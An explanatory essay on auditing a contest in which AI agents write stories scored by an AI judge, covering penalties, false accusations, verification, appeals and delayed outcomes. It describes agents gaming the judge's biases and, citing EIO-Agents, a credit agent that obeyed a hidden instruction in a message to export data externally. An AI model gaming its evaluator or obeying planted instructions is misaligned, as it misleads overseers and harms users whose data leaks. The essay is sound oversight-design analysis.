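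Penalties are easiest to justify when a repeat run can show whether an operator cheated. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) applies this to machines that run AI models for other people. To deter cheating, the chance of a repeat run has to exceed roughly the cost of running the model divided by the reward and deposit at stake. If the run costs one cent and a dollar is at stake, checking slightly more than 1% of jobs is enough. Honest operators won't be penalized, because their output will match the repeat run.

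Auditors of stories, however, can condemn honest work. If they audit 5% of stories and wrongly condemn 10% of the honest ones they audit, the expected loss per honest story is 5% × 10% × 323, or about 1.6 points. That loss falls entirely on the one honest story in 200 that receives the full 323-point penalty.

These mistakes also weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that, in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, convicting an innocent person undermines deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. Honest writers now risk punishment too, so deterrence depends on the difference between the rates at which cheating and honest writers are condemned. In the example, the necessary penalty rises from 323 to 9.7/(0.05 × 0.5), or 388.

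If the offence is a matter of taste, such as "writing to please the judge", auditors may condemn honest writers almost as often as cheats. Suppose they condemn 60% of the cheats they audit and 40% of the honest writers. The penalty must then be 970 points to deter cheating, and an honest story loses an average of 19.4 points, nearly twice what a successful cheat gains. If auditors condemn honest experimental stories as often as they condemn cheats, no penalty can give experimental writers a reason to be honest. An organiser should therefore use verdicts about taste to correct scores, and reserve penalties for offences that somebody can demonstrate, such as a forged signature or a copied story.

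More frequent audits allow smaller penalties. If the organiser audited half of the stories in the original example, a penalty of about 23 would be enough, and the expected penalty for an honest story would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show why an organiser may still prefer rare audits with harsh penalties. Whether people cheat depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. The organiser pays for frequent checks, while innocent people bear the harm of false accusations. In their model, overall welfare is highest when auditing is just intensive enough to deter cheating.

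The size of a penalty is also limited in practice, because a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*). If an agent's deposit is 50 points, the organiser has to audit about 28% of stories.

Evolution creates a further problem, because an agent may exploit the judge without responding to incentives. Suppose all ten of an agent's stories exploit the judge, and the organiser disqualifies the agent if auditors detect this in any of them. At the original rates, the agent survives the audit 74% of the time. If it would otherwise win and leave ten copies, it still leaves 7.4 on average, while a typical agent leaves one. Correcting the whole lineage's scores is more effective, because it removes the advantage without auditors having to catch each agent.

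### Proven and judged claims in EIO-Agents

An organiser who punishes only offences that can be proven needs a rule for what counts as proof. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes such a rule for evaluations of AI agents. Its specification breaks each evaluation into separate claims about the agent's behaviour and labels each claim proven or unproven.

A claim counts as proven only if program code or an identified person decided it and it cites precisely located evidence of what the agent did. If that evidence shows only part of the claimed behaviour, it must also recur in every repeat test. An AI jury's verdict never counts as proven, even if unanimous. The system then recommends passing the agent, blocking it, or sending the case to a person for review. Only a proven failure or a use the operator prohibited in advance can lead to an automatic block.

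Bousetouane applied the rules to three evaluations of agents for credit decisions, exam grading and healthcare administration. The AI juries produced 47 findings, none of which counted as proven. This follows from the rule, so it doesn't show that the juries were wrong. However, 70 other jury decisions rested only on quotations that appeared in none of the source material, which is separate evidence that the juries made mistakes.

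The only proven finding was that the credit agent obeyed an instruction, hidden in a message, to export data to an outside address. A log recorded the export, and the behaviour recurred in all five repeat tests. The exam-grading agent also obeyed a hidden instruction, but not in any of its five repeat tests. Both agents received an overall score of 49, but the system blocked the credit agent and sent the exam-grading agent to human review. Bousetouane's company maintains the specification. Three examples are too few to show how well it works in practice.

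In the story contest, a program could prove that an entry is too long or copies another entry, but an AI judge's opinion that the ending is sentimental would remain a judgement. The specification works less well when a person gives that opinion, because it can count an identified person's decision as proven even if other readers would disagree. The organiser needs a separate label for human judgements of taste. Proven claims, like rubrics, are more useful for rejecting entries than for choosing winners.

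### Sales, rereading and citations

Readers' behavior months later can provide further evidence. They may buy a writer's next book, reread a story or recommend it to a friend, and researchers may cite a paper. Agents can't tune their stories to these outcomes during the contest, because the outcomes don't exist yet. Later outcomes may also show that a first impression was misleading, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of persuasion tend to fade.

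Landesberg and Narayan observe that teams often rely on easy-to-collect scores because long-term outcomes are hard to measure. They suggest using a small sample to learn how these scores relate to the outcome, then checking whether that relationship still holds for each new system. A contest could do the same with rereading as the outcome. But if the relationship takes six months to measure, the agents may have changed completely by then.

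Delayed outcomes are also biased. Sales depend on price, publicity and the author's reputation. People may reread a story because they loved it, because the ending confused them, or because a teacher assigned it. Papers in large fields or on fashionable topics get more citations, and a paper can be cited because it is wrong. If later contests reward any of these outcomes, agents will adapt to them too, for example by writing confusing endings that make people reread the story.

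The contest also affects outcomes such as sales, because only the winners are published and promoted. To make a fair comparison, the organiser could publish some randomly chosen losing stories alongside the winners, in similar positions and without saying which won. If 12% of readers return to a winner and 9% to a losing story, detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,600 readers in each group, and more if opinions vary a lot between stories.

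### A complete scheme for the story contest

The organiser can combine these methods, using each for the part of the problem where it works best. In this version of the contest, the hundred agents belong to ten lineages, and each agent writes ten stories per round for fifty rounds.

| Layer | What it covers | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Story length, copied text, the judge's scores and the final ranking | A bad story can pass every check |
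| Attestation | Which agent wrote each story and which version of the judge scored it | Attackers can steal keys or exploit faulty chips |
| Scoring | An AI judge from a different developer scores all 1,000 stories | Agents can exploit its biases between audits |
| Audit | Every fifth round, readers mark 30 random stories from each lineage | Readers may share a bias or miss differences within a lineage |
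| Appeal | Entrants can challenge factual errors and low scores | Nobody appeals against a score that is too high |
| Later check | After six months, readers report which stories they reread or recommended | The results arrive too late to help most agents |

To recompute results, the organiser can copy the two-stage procedure in *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifying AI models' output. Randomly chosen machines repeat a few runs as a routine check, without penalties. If somebody formally disputes a result, a larger committee repeats the run, and the operator loses its deposit if at least two-thirds of the committee find a mismatch. Signed records then confirm that the judge hasn't changed between rounds, but, like any attestation, they don't show that its scores are right.

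Each story's final score is the judge's score plus the latest correction for its lineage. An audit of ten lineages takes 300 readings, or 20 hours at four minutes each, and the ten audits in the contest take 200 hours. Reading all 50,000 stories would take more than 3,300 hours.

Each lineage's correction has a margin of error of roughly half a point, so the winner's curse applies here too. If all ten lineages are equally good, the one with the highest corrected average will look about 0.4 points better than it is. The organiser should not discard the others over a difference that small.

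Factual appeals are settled by recomputation or by a person who checks the evidence. For appeals about taste, five new readers score the story for a flat fee, which gives them no reason to guess the popular answer. Their average replaces the judge's score even if it is lower, which discourages entrants from appealing repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score. The organiser must keep appealed scores out of the audit, because entrants will mostly appeal when they think the judge has underrated them.

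Auditors need similar protection. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), a design for vetting add-ons to AI models, fines auditors who disagree with the final committee verdict. In its simulations, auditors who were 65 to 70% accurate lost money under the chosen fine. That may be reasonable for security checks, but the lawyers in JudgmentBench picked the document intended to be better only 67% of the time. Such a fine could drive away ordinary readers, and a higher one could make honest auditors avoid difficult cases. The story contest should pay its readers a flat fee and repeat some stories to check their consistency.

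In the late case considered earlier, quality would fall by about 0.7 points in the five rounds between audits while the scores kept rising. The organiser should therefore keep copies of discarded agents, so that it can restore an earlier generation if an audit shows a decline. Within a lineage, the judge's scores alone still determine which agents survive, so the agents that best exploit the judge will spread until the next audit lowers the score of the whole lineage, including its honest members.

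A new kind of story is also at risk. If a single agent starts writing experimental fiction, its ten stories are too few to calculate a separate correction, and the correction for its lineage is based on more conventional work. If the judge dislikes the stories, the agent may disappear before any reader sees them. Protecting each new style for a few rounds would help, but someone would have to decide which styles count as new.

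Adding layers helps less if they all make the same mistakes. If three independent checks each miss 20% of bad stories, together they miss fewer than 1%, but if they tend to miss the same stories, they may still miss nearly 20%. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that build complete works such as documents and videos, warns that AI judges may add little independent evidence when they share the preferences of the model that produced the work. Human judges can share preferences too. If the auditors and the appeal readers both find experimental fiction tiresome, the contest can eliminate it even though every layer works as designed. The six-month check might reveal the mistake, but only if the organiser published some of the rejected stories and readers with different tastes found them.
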